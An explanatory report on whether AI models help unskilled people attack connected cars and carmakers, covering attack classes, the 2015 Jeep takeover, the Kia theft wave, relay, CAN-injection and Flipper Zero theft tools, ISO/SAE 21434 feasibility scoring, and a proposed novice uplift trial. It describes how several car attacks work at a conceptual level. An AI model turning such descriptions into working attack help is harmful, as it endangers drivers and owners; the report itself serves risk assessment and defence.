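# Whether AI Tools Let Unskilled People Attack Cars and Carmakers

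## What does it take to attack a connected car or its maker?

A connected car exchanges data with its maker's servers, or with other outside systems, over a wireless link. The link lets an owner unlock the doors from a phone and lets the maker diagnose faults and update software remotely. It also gives outsiders something to attack. For years, any ambitious attack required someone who understood electronics, could work out what a program does without its source code, or knew how web servers go wrong. AI models can now supply much of that knowledge, and some of them can act on it. Whether untrained people can now carry out attacks is hard to answer for cars in general, because the skills needed differ so much from one part of the system to the next.

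### From the phone to the door lock

When an owner taps "unlock" in the maker's phone app, the app sends a request over the internet to the backend, the maker's servers that hold customer accounts and send commands to cars. The set of requests that a server accepts from apps and other programs is called its API. The backend should then check that the owner has logged in and that the account is linked to that car.

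The backend then sends the command over the mobile network to the telematics unit, the part of the car with a mobile connection. Modern cars keep that connection open all the time because remote diagnostics and software updates also use it, according to *Security Analysis of LTE Connectivity in Connected Cars* (Bitsikas, Veara and Ranganathan, 2025). The telematics unit checks the command and turns it into a message on the CAN bus, the shared wiring and message format through which many of a car's control units communicate. According to *Smart Car Privacy* (2025), most designs also have a central gateway, a small computer that joins the car's separate internal networks. A gateway can block messages that shouldn't pass from one network to another. The command finally reaches the door's electronic control unit (ECU), a small computer that runs one function, such as braking or, in this case,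 the lock.

An old weakness of the CAN bus is that it has no built-in way to check who sent a message, and every unit on the bus receives every message (Nguyen Dinh, 2026, *When Cars Get Hacked*). On a plain CAN bus, the door unit will therefore unlock the door for any device that sends the right message.

An attacker could open the door in several ways. They could send the backend a request it should refuse, take over the telematics unit or the computer behind the dashboard screen, or plug a device into the bus. They could also bypass that whole route and imitate the owner's key by radio, or target the people who run the servers.

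### Five classes of attack

Attacks on connected cars and their makers can be grouped into five classes, each with its own target and means of access: backends and apps; infotainment and firmware; in-car networks and diagnostics; keyless entry; and company staff, suppliers and factories.

The best account of the first four comes from Wang, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding and Characterizing Vulnerabilities in Intelligent Connected Vehicles through Real-World Exploits*. They ran eight hacking competitions in China between January 2023 and April 2024, on 48 cars from 19 makers, and also took reports from researchers outside the competitions. They collected 649 flaws that they could reproduce on real vehicles and identified the skills used to find them. Penetration testing means attacking a system with permission to find its weak points. Reverse engineering means working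 out how a program functions from its finished form.

| Location of the flaw | Flaws | Skills most often behind the find |
|---|---|---|
| Backend ("cloud platform") | 245 | Penetration testing (243) |
| Infotainment | 208 | Reverse engineering and code audit (146 each), copying out the firmware (135) |
| Phone app | 66 | Reverse engineering, code audit and unpacking the app (63 each) |
| Control units | 46 | Reverse engineering, code audit and copying out the firmware (19 each) |
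| Networks | 31 | Automated guessing and scanning for open ports (15 each) |
| Telematics unit | 28 | Reverse engineering, code audit and copying out the firmware (21 each) |
| Radio, including contactless keys | 15 | Traffic analysis (14) |
| Charging post | 10 | Penetration testing (6) |

About 95 percent of the people who found these flaws had competed in security contests before, and more than 85 percent had over three years of experience in car security research. The table therefore shows how skilled people worked, not the minimum skill an attack requires. Many of the flaws were simple. Weak passwords caused 75 of them, and Wang and colleagues blame the industry's neglect of basic practice more than they blame advanced attackers. Finding a flaw also usually takes more skill than using one that someone else has already described.

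Attacks on backends and apps need the least equipment. The attacker works over the internet with a laptop and often an ordinary customer account, and needs to know about web security but little about cars. Since one backend serves a whole fleet, a single missing ownership check can expose every car the server controls. Wang and colleagues rated nine of the 649 flaws in their study critical, mainly because each affected a whole brand or model, or more than 300,000 vehicles. Four of the nine were in the backend.

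Infotainment and firmware attacks target the dashboard computer, the telematics unit and the software stored in them (firmware). The attacker first needs hardware to study. A whole car is expensive, but a second-hand part is often enough, so *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026) counts the car's owner, and an analyst with a unit taken from another car, among the attackers makers should plan for. The attacker also needs bench equipment to read the memory chips and the skill to reverse engineer their contents.

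How many cars one successful attack reaches depends on how the attacker gets in. A flaw that needs a USB stick gives access to one car at a time, while one reachable over the mobile network may give access to every car with the same firmware. Radio attacks on the mobile link fall somewhere in between. Bitsikas and colleagues found that a false base station could hijack the connection of a Tesla Model 3 or Cybertruck, but the attacker needs radio equipment and has to be near the car. Nguyen Dinh warns that an attacker who controls the update server could push malicious firmware to thousands of vehicles at once, which would be an attack on a backend as well as on firmware.

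Attackers usually reach in-car networks and diagnostics through the port that mechanics plug their testers into. European law requires makers to fit one, and it often connects to part of the CAN bus. *pwnobd* (Gesteira-Miñarro, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers have used such ports to operate a car's windows, unlock it and disable its brakes while it was moving. The port is normally inside the locked car, but some drivers leave a wireless device plugged into it to read fuel or fault data on a phone, and then an attacker may only have to stand nearby. The equipment is cheap. Gesteira-Miñarro and colleagues worked without a car, using a phone, a hobbyist's single-board computer and a box that imitates a control unit.

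The hard part is working out which message does what, because that changes from model to model. A successful attack usually affects only one car, with two exceptions. First, if a maker protects a control unit with the same secret key across a fleet, an attacker can get the key for every car of that model from one copy of the firmware. Second, *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) shows that flaws in a car's network-facing parts can expose its diagnostic functions remotely, without a cable.

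A thief can defeat keyless entry without touching the car's software. A car with a contactless key unlocks when it detects the key close by. In a relay attack, the thief uses radios to carry signals between the car and a key that is further away. In a replay attack, the thief records a signal and transmits it later. Both require the thief to be within radio range of the car, the key or both. Inventing such an attack takes knowledge of radio and often of cryptography, but using one may take hardly any because ready-made theft devices exist. Although each theft yields only one car, the weakness affects the whole model, which helps to explain why three of the nine critical flaws were in radio parts.

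Attackers can target a carmaker's staff, suppliers or factories without access to a car, by going after an employee's mailbox, a supplier's login or the computers that run a production line. These attacks often start with phishing (messages that trick a person into giving up a password or opening a harmful file). Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks for *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, and listed phishing and malware among seven attack patterns worth tracking. Breaking into a carmaker's office systems takes much the same knowledge as breaking into a bank's, namely some skill at persuasion and an understanding of corporate networks. A successful attack may stop a factory without affecting any vehicle. It may also give the attacker the staff accounts that control the backend, and through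 them the fleet.

### The 2015 Jeep attack

An attack that starts on the internet and ends at the brakes has to cross several of these classes in turn. The standard example is Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek's remote takeover of a Jeep Cherokee in 2015. Fortune (2015) reported that they took over the car from miles away while a Wired journalist drove it on a highway. Cadence's *Automotive Security* (2016) records that Miller, then a security engineer at Twitter, had a doctorate and had worked for the US National Security Agency. Valasek directed vehicle security research at the firm IOActive.

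*Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* (Valasek and Miller, 2015) describes its attack on a Jeep as the culmination of three years of research. That research built on the work of university teams in Washington and San Diego, who stopped a car's engine through its CAN bus in 2010 and did it remotely a year later. In 2012 Miller and Valasek won a grant from DARPA, the US military's research agency, and began studying a Ford and a Toyota. They took a year to work out which CAN messages did what on those two cars. In 2014 they compared the network designs of many models and chose the Jeep because it had many ways in, a simple internal network and plenty of computer-controlled features.

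The easy part was the first step, running their own code on the Jeep's infotainment unit. The unit had a service that accepted commands without a password, and the pair describe this step as "trivial". They first reached the service over the car's Wi-Fi, at a range of about 30 metres, and then found that any device on the Sprint mobile network could reach it from anywhere in the United States.

That gave them control of the radio and air conditioning and access to the car's location, but not control of the steering. The infotainment unit's main processor could not send CAN messages, so they reverse engineered the firmware of a second chip that could, and replaced it with an altered version. They also needed messages that the control units would accept. Many of these carried a checksum, a number computed from the rest of the message, and the pair found the formula by reverse engineering the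 parking-assist unit's firmware. Even then, most control units ignored diagnostic commands above about 5 to 10 miles per hour, so the pair could disable the brakes or take over the steering only at low speed. They needed another year to turn the wheel sharply on a fast-moving Jeep (Fowler, 2016).

Miller and Valasek told Fiat Chrysler about each problem as they found it, so the dates of their reports show roughly where the time went. They reported the open service in October 2014, the reprogramming of the second chip in March 2015 and the access over the mobile network in May. Reprogramming the chip, the hard step, came about five months after finding the open service, the easy one. It was possible only because the chip accepted new software without checking where it came from. In *Lessons Learned from Hacking a Car*, Miller (2019) doubts that the two would have carried on past the infotainment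 unit if the chip had checked.

Once the attack existed, Miller could use it from his living room on any of 1.4 million vehicles, and Fiat Chrysler recalled that many. The pair published over 300 pages and all their tools, yet hardly anyone followed with work on other cars. By 2019 Miller could name only one other group with similar results, Keen Security Lab in China. He attributed this partly to "a large barrier of entry". This is decent evidence that documents and tools alone did not turn newcomers into car hackers, though the price of a test car must have put some people off too. Carmakers also had trouble finding skilled people. *Towards a New Configurable and Practical Remote Automotive Security Testing Platform* (2024) describes a talent pool so small that most makers and suppliers could not test every product in-house.

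### What AI could add

The AI systems involved are mostly large language models, which learn from large amounts of text. How much skill a user still needs depends on how much of the work the model does. A model that only answers questions can explain what kind of processor the Jeep's second chip is and how people usually study one, but the user has to know what to ask and then do everything by hand. A model that writes code can produce the program that computes the checksum, but the user must run it, notice when it fails and describe the failure. An AI agent is a language model that plans steps, runs tools, reads the results and continues without a person directing each step. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines an agent by its use of tools and its pursuit of goals with "little to no human oversight". With an agent, the user hands over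 the firmware and states the aim. The user still has to get the firmware out of the car beforehand and judge whether the agent's answer is right.

Uplift is how much more an attacker achieves with AI than the same attacker would with other available help. For cars, that help includes search engines, owners' forums, ready-made theft devices and the 300 pages from Miller and Valasek. If a beginner could have copied an attack from a published paper, a chatbot explaining it does not by itself show uplift.

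The word "uplift" has no settled use. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), researchers at RAND, a US research institute, count any gain in human performance from AI, the UK's AI Security Institute associates the word with harmful tasks by bad actors, and OpenAI has applied it to the improvement of one model over an earlier one. Studies usually measure uplift by comparing a group that has the model with a group that does not, which is the definition of an uplift study that *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes. If the second group also has to work without the internet, the study will overstate how much the AI helps.

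Two claims about uplift often run together in talk of AI and hacking. One is that AI makes experts faster. The other is that AI lets novices do what they could not do before. Rodriguez and colleagues call the gain in speed and scale "throughput uplift", and the spread of sophisticated attacks to more people "capability uplift". A formula from *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) shows why the two are easy to confuse:

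volume uplift = (attempts per attacker × number of attackers, with AI) ÷ (attempts per attacker × number of attackers, without AI)

Suppose ten experts each attempt four attacks a year, for a total of forty. If AI doubles their pace, the total rises to eighty. The total also rises to eighty if their pace stays the same but AI brings in ten newcomers who make four attempts each. The volume uplift is 2 in both cases, so counting attacks would not show which one had happened. The skill barrier, which is the expertise a person needs before an attack becomes feasible for them, falls only in the second case.

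The claim that AI makes skilled attackers faster needs different evidence from the claim that it lets unskilled people attack. If a researcher finds a flaw in a day with an agent, where it used to take a week, that supports the first claim but is almost no evidence for the second, because the researcher knew which car to pick, where to look and which of the agent's findings were nonsense. Supporting the second claim requires showing that someone without those skills fails with ordinary help but succeeds with AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that studies state whether their subjects are novices or experts, since results for one group may not apply to the other.

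"Novice" also means different things for different classes of attack. Nguyen Dinh tested web and mobile apps professionally and knew APIs well, but still found it hard to move into car security, with few mentors and little documentation. Someone with that background is an expert on backends but almost a beginner on the CAN bus. AI could plausibly close that gap while doing much less for someone who has neither skill.

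## How did people without expertise attack cars before AI tools?

Before AI tools existed, someone who knew nothing about electronics or software could steal a modern car by copying a video or buying a device, because someone more skilled had already worked out the method and shared or sold it. Any help from AI adds to what these videos and devices already made possible. They made some kinds of attack very easy but left others about as hard as before.

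### The Kia and Hyundai thefts

The best-documented wave of car theft by novices involved no hacking. An immobilizer is a circuit that stops the engine from starting unless it detects the right electronic code in the key. In the 2015 model year, immobilizers were standard on 96 percent of other makers' US model lines but only 26 percent of Hyundai's and Kia's, according to *Reductions in Hyundai and Kia comprehensive losses* (Huang, 2025), an analysis of insurance claims for the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI). Thieves found a quick way to start cars without immobilizers, using no key or special equipment. Young people who became known as the Kia Boys then spread the method through social media videos.

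Thefts rose fastest in Wisconsin, where HLDI estimated that theft claims for Hyundais and Kias were over 30 times higher in 2021 than in 2019. In Minnesota's Twin Cities, thieves took 384 Hyundais and Kias in 2021 and 3,293 in 2022, according to *Attorney General Ellison leads multistate settlement with Hyundai and Kia* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2025). The office linked the 2022 thefts in Minneapolis to five homicides and 265 road accidents. Nationally, theft claims for the two brands reached 11.7 per 1,000 insured cars a year in the second half of 2023, compared with 1.4 for all other makes (Auto Connected Car News, 2025).

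The cars had hardly changed. Models going back to 2011 had the weakness, yet before 2020 owners of Hyundais and Kias made theft claims at about the national rate. Claims across all makes stayed fairly level from 2019 to 2024, so a general rise in car theft can't explain the surge. The difference was that more people knew the trick, though Huang attributes the rise only "partly" to the videos. Claims for the two brands began climbing in mid-2020, so some thieves may have known the method before it became widely known.

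By contrast, almost nobody built on the 2015 Jeep attack. Someone who had read Miller and Valasek's work still needed months of reverse engineering to attack a different car, whereas the Kia videos showed a method that viewers could try immediately. Published instructions seem to create novice attackers only when following them takes very little skill.

The free method also attracted people who weren't stealing for money. An investigator quoted in IIHS's *Hyundais, Kias are easy targets amid boom in vehicle thefts* thought the thieves abandoned most of the cars, since forcing the ignition damages a car so much that it is hard to resell. Few joyriders would have paid thousands for a device that did the same thing.

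Hyundai and Kia began offering a software update in February 2023. If the driver of an updated car locks the doors with the remote, the engine will start only with a key in the ignition. Huang found 46 percent fewer theft claims for updated cars than for eligible cars without the update, after adjusting for factors such as model, location and driver's age. Vandalism claims were 50 percent higher, possibly because thieves broke in and then failed to start the engine. Owners chose whether to get the update, so differences between those who did and those who didn't may explain some of the difference in claims.

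By December 2024, theft claims for the eligible cars had fallen by about 70 percent from their peak in mid-2023, but they were still about 10 or 11 per 1,000 insured cars a year, compared with a national average below three. Only 41 percent of eligible Hyundais had received the update. The states alleged that thieves could bypass it, and in December 2025 a group of 35 attorneys general reached a settlement with the two makers. Hyundai and Kia agreed to put immobilizers in all their future US cars and to fit a metal guard around the ignition free of charge, which they estimate could cost more than $500 million.

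### Devices that do the skilled part

Cars with immobilizers are harder to steal, and a trade developed in devices for stealing them. At first, thieves used tools made for mechanics. IEEE Spectrum's *Car Thieves Use Handheld Electronics to Steal Keyless Cars* describes thieves buying workshop key programmers on eBay. In 2016, Houston police arrested two men over more than 100 thefts. Fiat Chrysler said thieves had used software intended for dealers and locksmiths, according to a report quoted in *Hackers Stealing Cars* (Schneier, 2016).

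Later products were made for crime. Eurojust's *Action against criminal group that stole hundreds of cars in France* (2022) reports that police in France, Latvia and Spain arrested 31 people in October 2022 over software that was marketed as a diagnostic tool but copied ignition keys. The Record's *European gang that sold car hacking tools to thieves arrested* lists developers, resellers and street thieves among those arrested. Only the developers needed to understand how the software worked.

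Relay devices are the simplest example of a tool that supplies the skill its user lacks. The device relays signals between the car and the real key inside the house. The car unlocks because the real key has replied, so the thief doesn't have to break any encryption. Owners can block the attack by keeping the key in a metal box, and some carmakers now supply keys that stop responding after lying still for a few minutes.

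These devices are expensive. Autocar's *New keyless car theft law 'won't stop the criminals'* (2025) cites one website that charged £2,500 to £30,000, and BBC's *Keyless car theft devices used by criminals sell for £20k online* found similar prices. An expert at Thatcham Research, which works with the car industry on security, told the BBC that organised gangs stealing to order had taken over from opportunists and were investing in the equipment. CV Show, a trade fair's news service, cites survey figures for 2022 to 2023 in which criminals used electronic devices in 40 percent of vehicle thefts in England and Wales. The figure is probably rough, because many victims can't know how their car was stolen.

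### The fake speaker

The best technical account of such a device followed the 2022 theft of a Toyota RAV4 belonging to Ian Tabor, a car security researcher. Tabor looked up the fault codes the car had sent to Toyota's servers around the time of the theft and suspected that the thieves had gained access to its CAN bus. He then found a website selling more than a hundred products for getting past car security, bought the one for his model and took it apart with Ken Tindell, a specialist in CAN systems.

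*The CAN Injection attack* (Tindell, 2023) describes how a thief connects the device to the car's wiring from outside and uses it to send a false message that the owner's key has been validated. The radio exchange between a RAV4 and its key is well encrypted, but the messages inside the car that report the result are not, so the engine and door units accept the false one. An added circuit stops other control units from sending messages while the device is working, and defeats some security hardware designed to catch false messages.

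The buyer doesn't need to know any of this. The electronics were hidden in the case of a Bluetooth speaker, and after connecting the device, the thief pressed the speaker's play button to unlock the doors. The thief still had to reach the right wires quickly, on a street, without wrecking a car meant for resale. That took some practice. The thieves damaged Tabor's car in at least one failed attempt before they drove it away.

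Products on the site cost up to €5,000, and sellers often advertised them as "emergency start" devices for locksmiths or owners who had lost their keys, according to SecurityWeek's *Thieves Use CAN Injection Hack to Steal Cars*. Tindell estimated in a longer account, reposted by CTFIoT, that Tabor's device contained about $10 worth of components. He also warned that a quick software fix wouldn't last, because the designer could alter the device to get around it. The lasting fix is to authenticate the messages inside the car with cryptography, which requires carmakers to create and manage secret keys for the control units.

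### Radio gadgets and key fobs

404 Media's *Inside the Underground Trade of 'Flipper Zero' Tech to Break into Cars* reported on a cheaper product in August 2025. The Flipper Zero is a palm-sized radio device sold legally to hobbyists and security testers. Two sellers, who called themselves Daniel and Derrow, offered firmware that turned it into a tool for opening cars. Most modern key fobs send a different code with each press, so a recorded code won't work later. The firmware captures the signal from one press and calculates the next code.

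Daniel charged $600, or $1,000 with updates and support, and claimed about 150 buyers over two years. His list named nearly 200 models. He had bought pieces of the code from other people. He tied each copy to one customer's gadget, but others then broke that protection. One of them, Cody Kociemba, predicted that "Kia Boys will be Flipper Boys by 2026".

Flipper Devices, the gadget's maker, disputes nearly all of this. In *Can Flipper Zero really steal your car?*, the company says the firmware only reuses weaknesses in an old code system that researchers documented in 2006, and that it can't start an engine. It argues that real thieves use purpose-built relay tools. Both sides have an interest in the dispute, since Daniel wants customers and Flipper Devices wants its product to stay legal. There was little evidence of harm in 2025. Another news outlet said it had tested the tool successfully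 on a car, but neither Hyundai nor Flipper Devices knew of a confirmed theft. Even if the tool can't start an engine, someone who unlocks a car with it can steal what's inside.

### Trend Micro's ranking of 29 attacks

All these examples involve theft. The most useful source on the wider range of attacks novices could manage is *Cybersecurity for Connected Cars*, a threat model by Huq, Gibson and colleagues for the security company Trend Micro that predates AI chatbots. It lists 29 remote attacks on connected cars and the road systems they communicate with, and scores each from 1 to 3 on the five questions of the DREAD method: how much damage the attack does, how reliably someone can repeat it, how easy it is to launch, how many users it affects and how easy it is to find the weakness. A total of 12 to 15 counts as high risk, 8 to 11 as medium and 5 to 7 as low.

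| Attack | Damage | Repeatable | Easy to launch | Users affected | Easy to find | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flooding road traffic systems with requests until they fail | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 15 (high) |
| Jamming a car's radar or laser sensors | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 13 (high) |
| Guessing passwords or abusing weak logins | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 11 (medium) |
| Sending malicious updates through a software supplier | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 9 (medium) |
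| Remotely hijacking a car through its CAN bus | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 (low) |

Five of the 29 attacks (17 percent) scored as high risk, 19 (66 percent) as medium and five as low. Hijacking a car scored as low risk despite having the top score for damage, because three of the five questions measure how easy an attack is, so a hard attack can't score high overall. Huq and colleagues say that a low-skilled attacker could carry out high-risk attacks such as jamming, while the low-risk ones need expert knowledge of the car.

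In the "easy to launch" column, seven of the 29 attacks got a 3, which Trend Micro defines as needing little or no knowledge of the system. Another seven got a 1, meaning they need an extremely skilled operator, and the other 15 fell in between. By this count, about a quarter of the attacks were already open to beginners before AI.

A small change in score can also change an attack's risk label. Four of the five low-risk attacks, including remote hijacking, scored 7, one point below medium. If AI raised hijacking's score for ease of launch by one point, hijacking would become medium risk. But if AI raised its scores for both ease of launch and ease of finding the weakness from 1 to 3, the total would be 11, which is still below high risk.

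These numbers are opinions, and Huq and colleagues call their method "opinion-based". They reported no check of whether other experts would give the same scores, and Trend Micro sells security products, so it gains when carmakers worry. The bigger problem here is that the list covers attacks over wireless networks but leaves out relay theft and CAN injection, which thieves actually use. The list is therefore better evidence of which attacks experts thought were hard than of what novices were doing.

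### What this leaves for AI to add

A thief who can buy a working device has little use for a chatbot that explains the CAN bus. By this argument, ready-made tools already let unskilled people attack cars, and AI could matter more by letting more people design such tools.

The gap between $10 of parts and a price in the thousands is only weak evidence that design skill is scarce, because gangs will pay a lot for a device that can steal an expensive car, whatever it cost to design, and few people want to risk prison by selling one. The sellers' work is better evidence. Daniel had to buy code from several people before he had a product. The French ring kept adapting its software as carmakers improved their security, according to Eurojust's statement in *Car theft ring used software to steal hundreds of vehicles*. That is continuing skilled work, which AI could plausibly speed up, though a designer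 also needs cars and parts to test on.

One good design can serve any number of buyers, and Daniel and Derrow claimed to cover nearly 200 models between them, so more designers wouldn't necessarily mean more thieves. They would probably bring lower prices, coverage of more models and faster workarounds for each fix. Price may matter most for novices. Organised gangs account for most vehicle thefts in the UK, according to Insurance Edge's *Thatcham Research welcomes new offences on car theft tech devices* (2026), and devices there cost thousands of pounds. In the United States, the Kia method cost nothing, and teenagers used it. The two countries differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that the price of devices still deterred some people once stealing a car no longer required skill.

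NVCRP's *New legislation strengthens action against keyless vehicle theft* explains that Britain's Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it an offence to make, possess, import, adapt or supply these devices without a legitimate purpose. If the ban makes the devices hard to buy, would-be thieves would have more need for help building them, so the same AI model would give them more uplift than it does now.

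The argument is much weaker for attacks other than theft. People build devices for crimes that pay, and a Trend Micro manager told ITS International that criminals had found no reliable way to make money from attacks on connected vehicle technology. None of the products described above gives its buyer control of a carmaker's servers or of a whole fleet. The closest ready-made help was general software such as Shodan, a search engine that finds devices exposed to the internet. Huq and colleagues rate it as easy to use but note that finding an exposed service was only the start of the Jeep attack. A novice who wanted to attack a carmaker's servers therefore had much less to buy or copy than a car thief did, so AI could make a bigger difference there.

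## How can a fall in the skill barrier be measured?

Carmakers already use a method from ISO/SAE 21434, the international standard for cybersecurity engineering in road vehicles, to score how hard an attack on a car would be. The attacker's expertise is part of the score. These scores matter to carmakers because UN Regulation No. 155 requires a risk assessment before a new type of vehicle can be approved. One way to measure AI's effect on the skill barrier is to score the same attack twice, once for an attacker with AI and once for an attacker without it. Another is to give AI to some novices but not others and compare how far each group gets.

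### The five factors

Under the standard, analysts trace each way an attacker could cause harm and rate how feasible it is. They combine that rating with the severity of the harm to get a risk value from 1 to 5. The standard doesn't prescribe a way to rate feasibility but gives three examples, two of which leave out the attacker's skill. According to *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, the simplest rates feasibility only by the attacker's position, so any attack over a network gets "high" and any attack that needs physical access gets "very low". Another uses four questions from CVSS, a general scoring system for software flaws. They cover where the attacker has to be, how complex the attack is, what access rights it needs and whether a user has to do something.

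Only the attack-potential method scores expertise. Analysts give points on five factors and add them up, and more points mean a harder attack.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time (to find the weakness, then develop and use the attack) | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Specialist expertise | Layperson 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the item (how secret the necessary information is) | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
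| Window of opportunity (access to the target) | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, purpose-built 7, several purpose-built kinds 9 |

A total of 0 to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. The standard gives these values only as examples, but researchers use them unchanged. *Security of the Image Processing Pipeline for Camera-based Sensing in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) does so for attacks on car cameras.

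The following invented example shows the arithmetic. Someone who works in a garage wants to alter the software in a control unit and needs information that the maker shares only with its partners. The right-hand column assumes that AI lets a proficient person do an expert's work, in a week instead of a month.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist expertise | 6 (expert) | 3 (proficient) |
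| Elapsed time | 4 (up to a month) | 1 (up to a week) |
| Knowledge of the item | 3 (restricted) | 3 |
| Window of opportunity | 4 (moderate) | 4 |
| Equipment | 4 (specialised) | 4 |
| Total | 21 (low feasibility) | 15 (medium feasibility) |

If the harm would be major, the standard's example matrix then raises the risk value from 2 to 3.

The two cuts are guesses, but they parallel the scores in *Automotive Hardware Attacks* for an attack that makes a chip skip a security check by briefly disturbing its power supply. The first person to attack that kind of chip needs up to a month and an expert's skill, while a follower who has the published procedure needs up to a week and only has to be proficient. So the example assumes that AI can help as much with an unpublished attack as a good write-up does with a published one, and the scoring method can't test that assumption.

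The other three factors stay the same, because a language model can't buy an oscilloscope or give the attacker more time alone with the car, and it usually can't supply a maker's internal documents. They add up to 11 points here, which is still in the high band, so enough help with time and expertise could make this attack easy. By contrast, an attack by a thief who needs purpose-built equipment (7 points) and has to work on a stranger's car unnoticed (10 points) starts at 17, and no amount of help with skill or speed would make it easier than medium.

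Of the three factors, knowledge is the most likely to change. In *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems*, ud din and Ahmed (2026) fed a simulated lane-keeping system false readings of the car's position in its lane. Earlier attacks like this needed confidential design data to avoid detection, but this one used a statistical model fitted to recordings of the car's normal network traffic. It pushed the car 1.25 metres sideways, enough to leave the lane, and no detector raised an alarm more than 2.4 percent of the time. The attack needed 13 fewer points than the version with design data, which raised its feasibility rating from low to high. This shows that software that learns from data can replace confidential design documents, but it isn't evidence about novices, because specialists built the attack and the statistical model was not a language model.

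### What the total hides

The total can fall even if the skill barrier doesn't. Elapsed time can add up to 19 points and expertise at most 8, and going from "up to a month" to "up to six months" alone adds 13. If an expert with AI finishes in three weeks a job that used to take five months, a total of 27 drops to 14 and the rating rises from very low to medium, although the attack still takes an expert. To claim that AI has let less skilled people in, an analyst would have to show that the expertise score itself fell.

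The rating can also stay the same when the skill barrier falls. An attack on a backend over the internet might score 0 for knowledge, access and equipment. If it takes an expert a month, the total is 10, which is already in the high band. If AI let a layperson carry out the same attack in one day, the total would fall to 0, but the rating would still be high. The rating is therefore least informative for attacks that need only skill and time, which are the ones AI could help with most.

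The standard also gives each attack a single expertise score. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* explains that smart card certifiers instead rate creating an attack separately from repeating it on another device. Only the designer of the CAN injector, for instance, had to be an expert. AI might help people create attacks without helping others repeat them, or the reverse.

The points also depend on the analyst's judgement. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* cites critics within the industry who found that the method gives inconsistent results and that analysts understand "window of opportunity" in very different ways. The paper's own scores for one attack, which uses an electromagnetic pulse to defeat a check on a control unit's software, range from 11 to 27 depending on whether someone has already published the method and who has access to the unit. That range covers all four ratings. Two analysts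 could therefore easily disagree by more than the six points that AI saved in the garage example.

### Attempts to bring AI into the rating

No one seems to have published a version of the scale with points adjusted for attackers who have AI. Anuja Sonalker, who ran the vehicle automation company STEER, raised the idea in *Cybersecurity Keynote*, a talk at a September 2023 workshop of the US standards institute NIST. The talk related the five factors to an adversary assisted by generative AI but put no numbers on them. NIST's *Standards and Performance Metrics for On-Road Automated Vehicles* (2024) summarises Sonalker as saying that AI would reduce the time, expertise and equipment an attack needs and widen the window of opportunity. The reductions in time and expertise are plausible. The summary gives no reason why AI would make equipment less necessary, and it is hard to see one for attacks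 on physical parts.

A more detailed proposal, *Graph of Effort* (Mehra, Aßmuth and Prieß, 2025), keeps the five factors unchanged and adds a separate score. It divides an attack into four steps, from choosing a victim to exploiting the flaw, and scores each with up to three yes-or-no questions. A step scores 0 if a ready-made AI tool exists for it, 1 if no tool exists but there are data to train one, 2 if there are no data but an attacker could generate them automatically, and 3 otherwise. The attack's score is the lowest score among its steps.

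That last rule fits car attacks badly. An attacker has to complete every step, so the hardest one determines who can manage the attack, but this scale would score a Jeep-style attack by its easiest step. Mehra and colleagues also assume an adversary with unlimited resources and broad knowledge of AI, to avoid underestimating anyone. This is reasonable for a defender setting priorities, but it leaves out novices. They acknowledge that the method still needs testing against real data.

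Other work uses AI to help the analyst. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* presents DefenseWeaver, which uses language models to map possible attack routes and score their feasibility. Companies have used it to produce more than 8,200 diagrams of these routes. It speeds up the scoring without changing its assumptions about the attacker. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3 (2026), a committee that works on the general evaluation method from which the car industry took its points, has started a project on applying attack potential to deep-learning technology. Its title suggests that the project concerns attacks on AI products rather than attackers who use AI.

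Outdated ratings could soon matter more. The engineering firm HORIBA MIRA (2025) described a draft companion to the standard that introduces a "targeted attack feasibility", the rating a maker wants an attack to have once protections are in place. Cars can stay in service for well over a decade, so a maker that aims for "low" at the design stage because it assumes only experts will try may miss its target years later, even if the car hasn't changed.

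### A trial with novices

A randomised trial in which people without expertise attempt an attack would give better evidence about the expertise score. Researchers would recruit adults who use computers every day but have no training in security, electronics or programming, and randomly assign them to use the internet either with a current AI model or without AI. Both groups would have the same time, pay and manuals. Each person would work alone at a test bench, a set of real control units wired together on a table as they would be in a car, with a door lock and a dashboard screen attached.

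The researchers supply the units and the tools, so everyone has the same access and equipment, and the trial measures the remaining factors, mainly expertise and time. Success on the bench would not show that the same person could gain access to somebody else's car.

The closest model is the eight-week laboratory trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Participants could attend four-hour sessions five days a week and used laptops and phones that the researchers provided. For the control group, the researchers blocked every AI tool they knew of, including the AI summaries in search results. That group could read discussion forums but could not post on them or ask for help by email or messaging. These limits on communication keep out hidden AI help, but they also make the control group weaker than real beginners, who can ask strangers for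 advice. A trial of keyless theft would also have to give the control group ready-made theft devices, or it would overstate what AI adds.

Few beginners will complete the whole attack, so a count of successes might be close to zero in both groups. It is better to score each stage a participant completes. On a test bench modelled on the Jeep attack, the stages could be finding a way into the infotainment unit, running a program on it, sending a message to the CAN bus and making a control unit act on it. These scores would show whether AI helps people through the early stages but no further.

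Average completion times can mislead because they include only people who finished. If two people without AI each succeed within a day, and ten people with AI succeed after three days on average, AI would appear to slow people down when it had actually let slower people finish. Comparing the share of each group that has reached a given stage by the end of each day avoids this problem.

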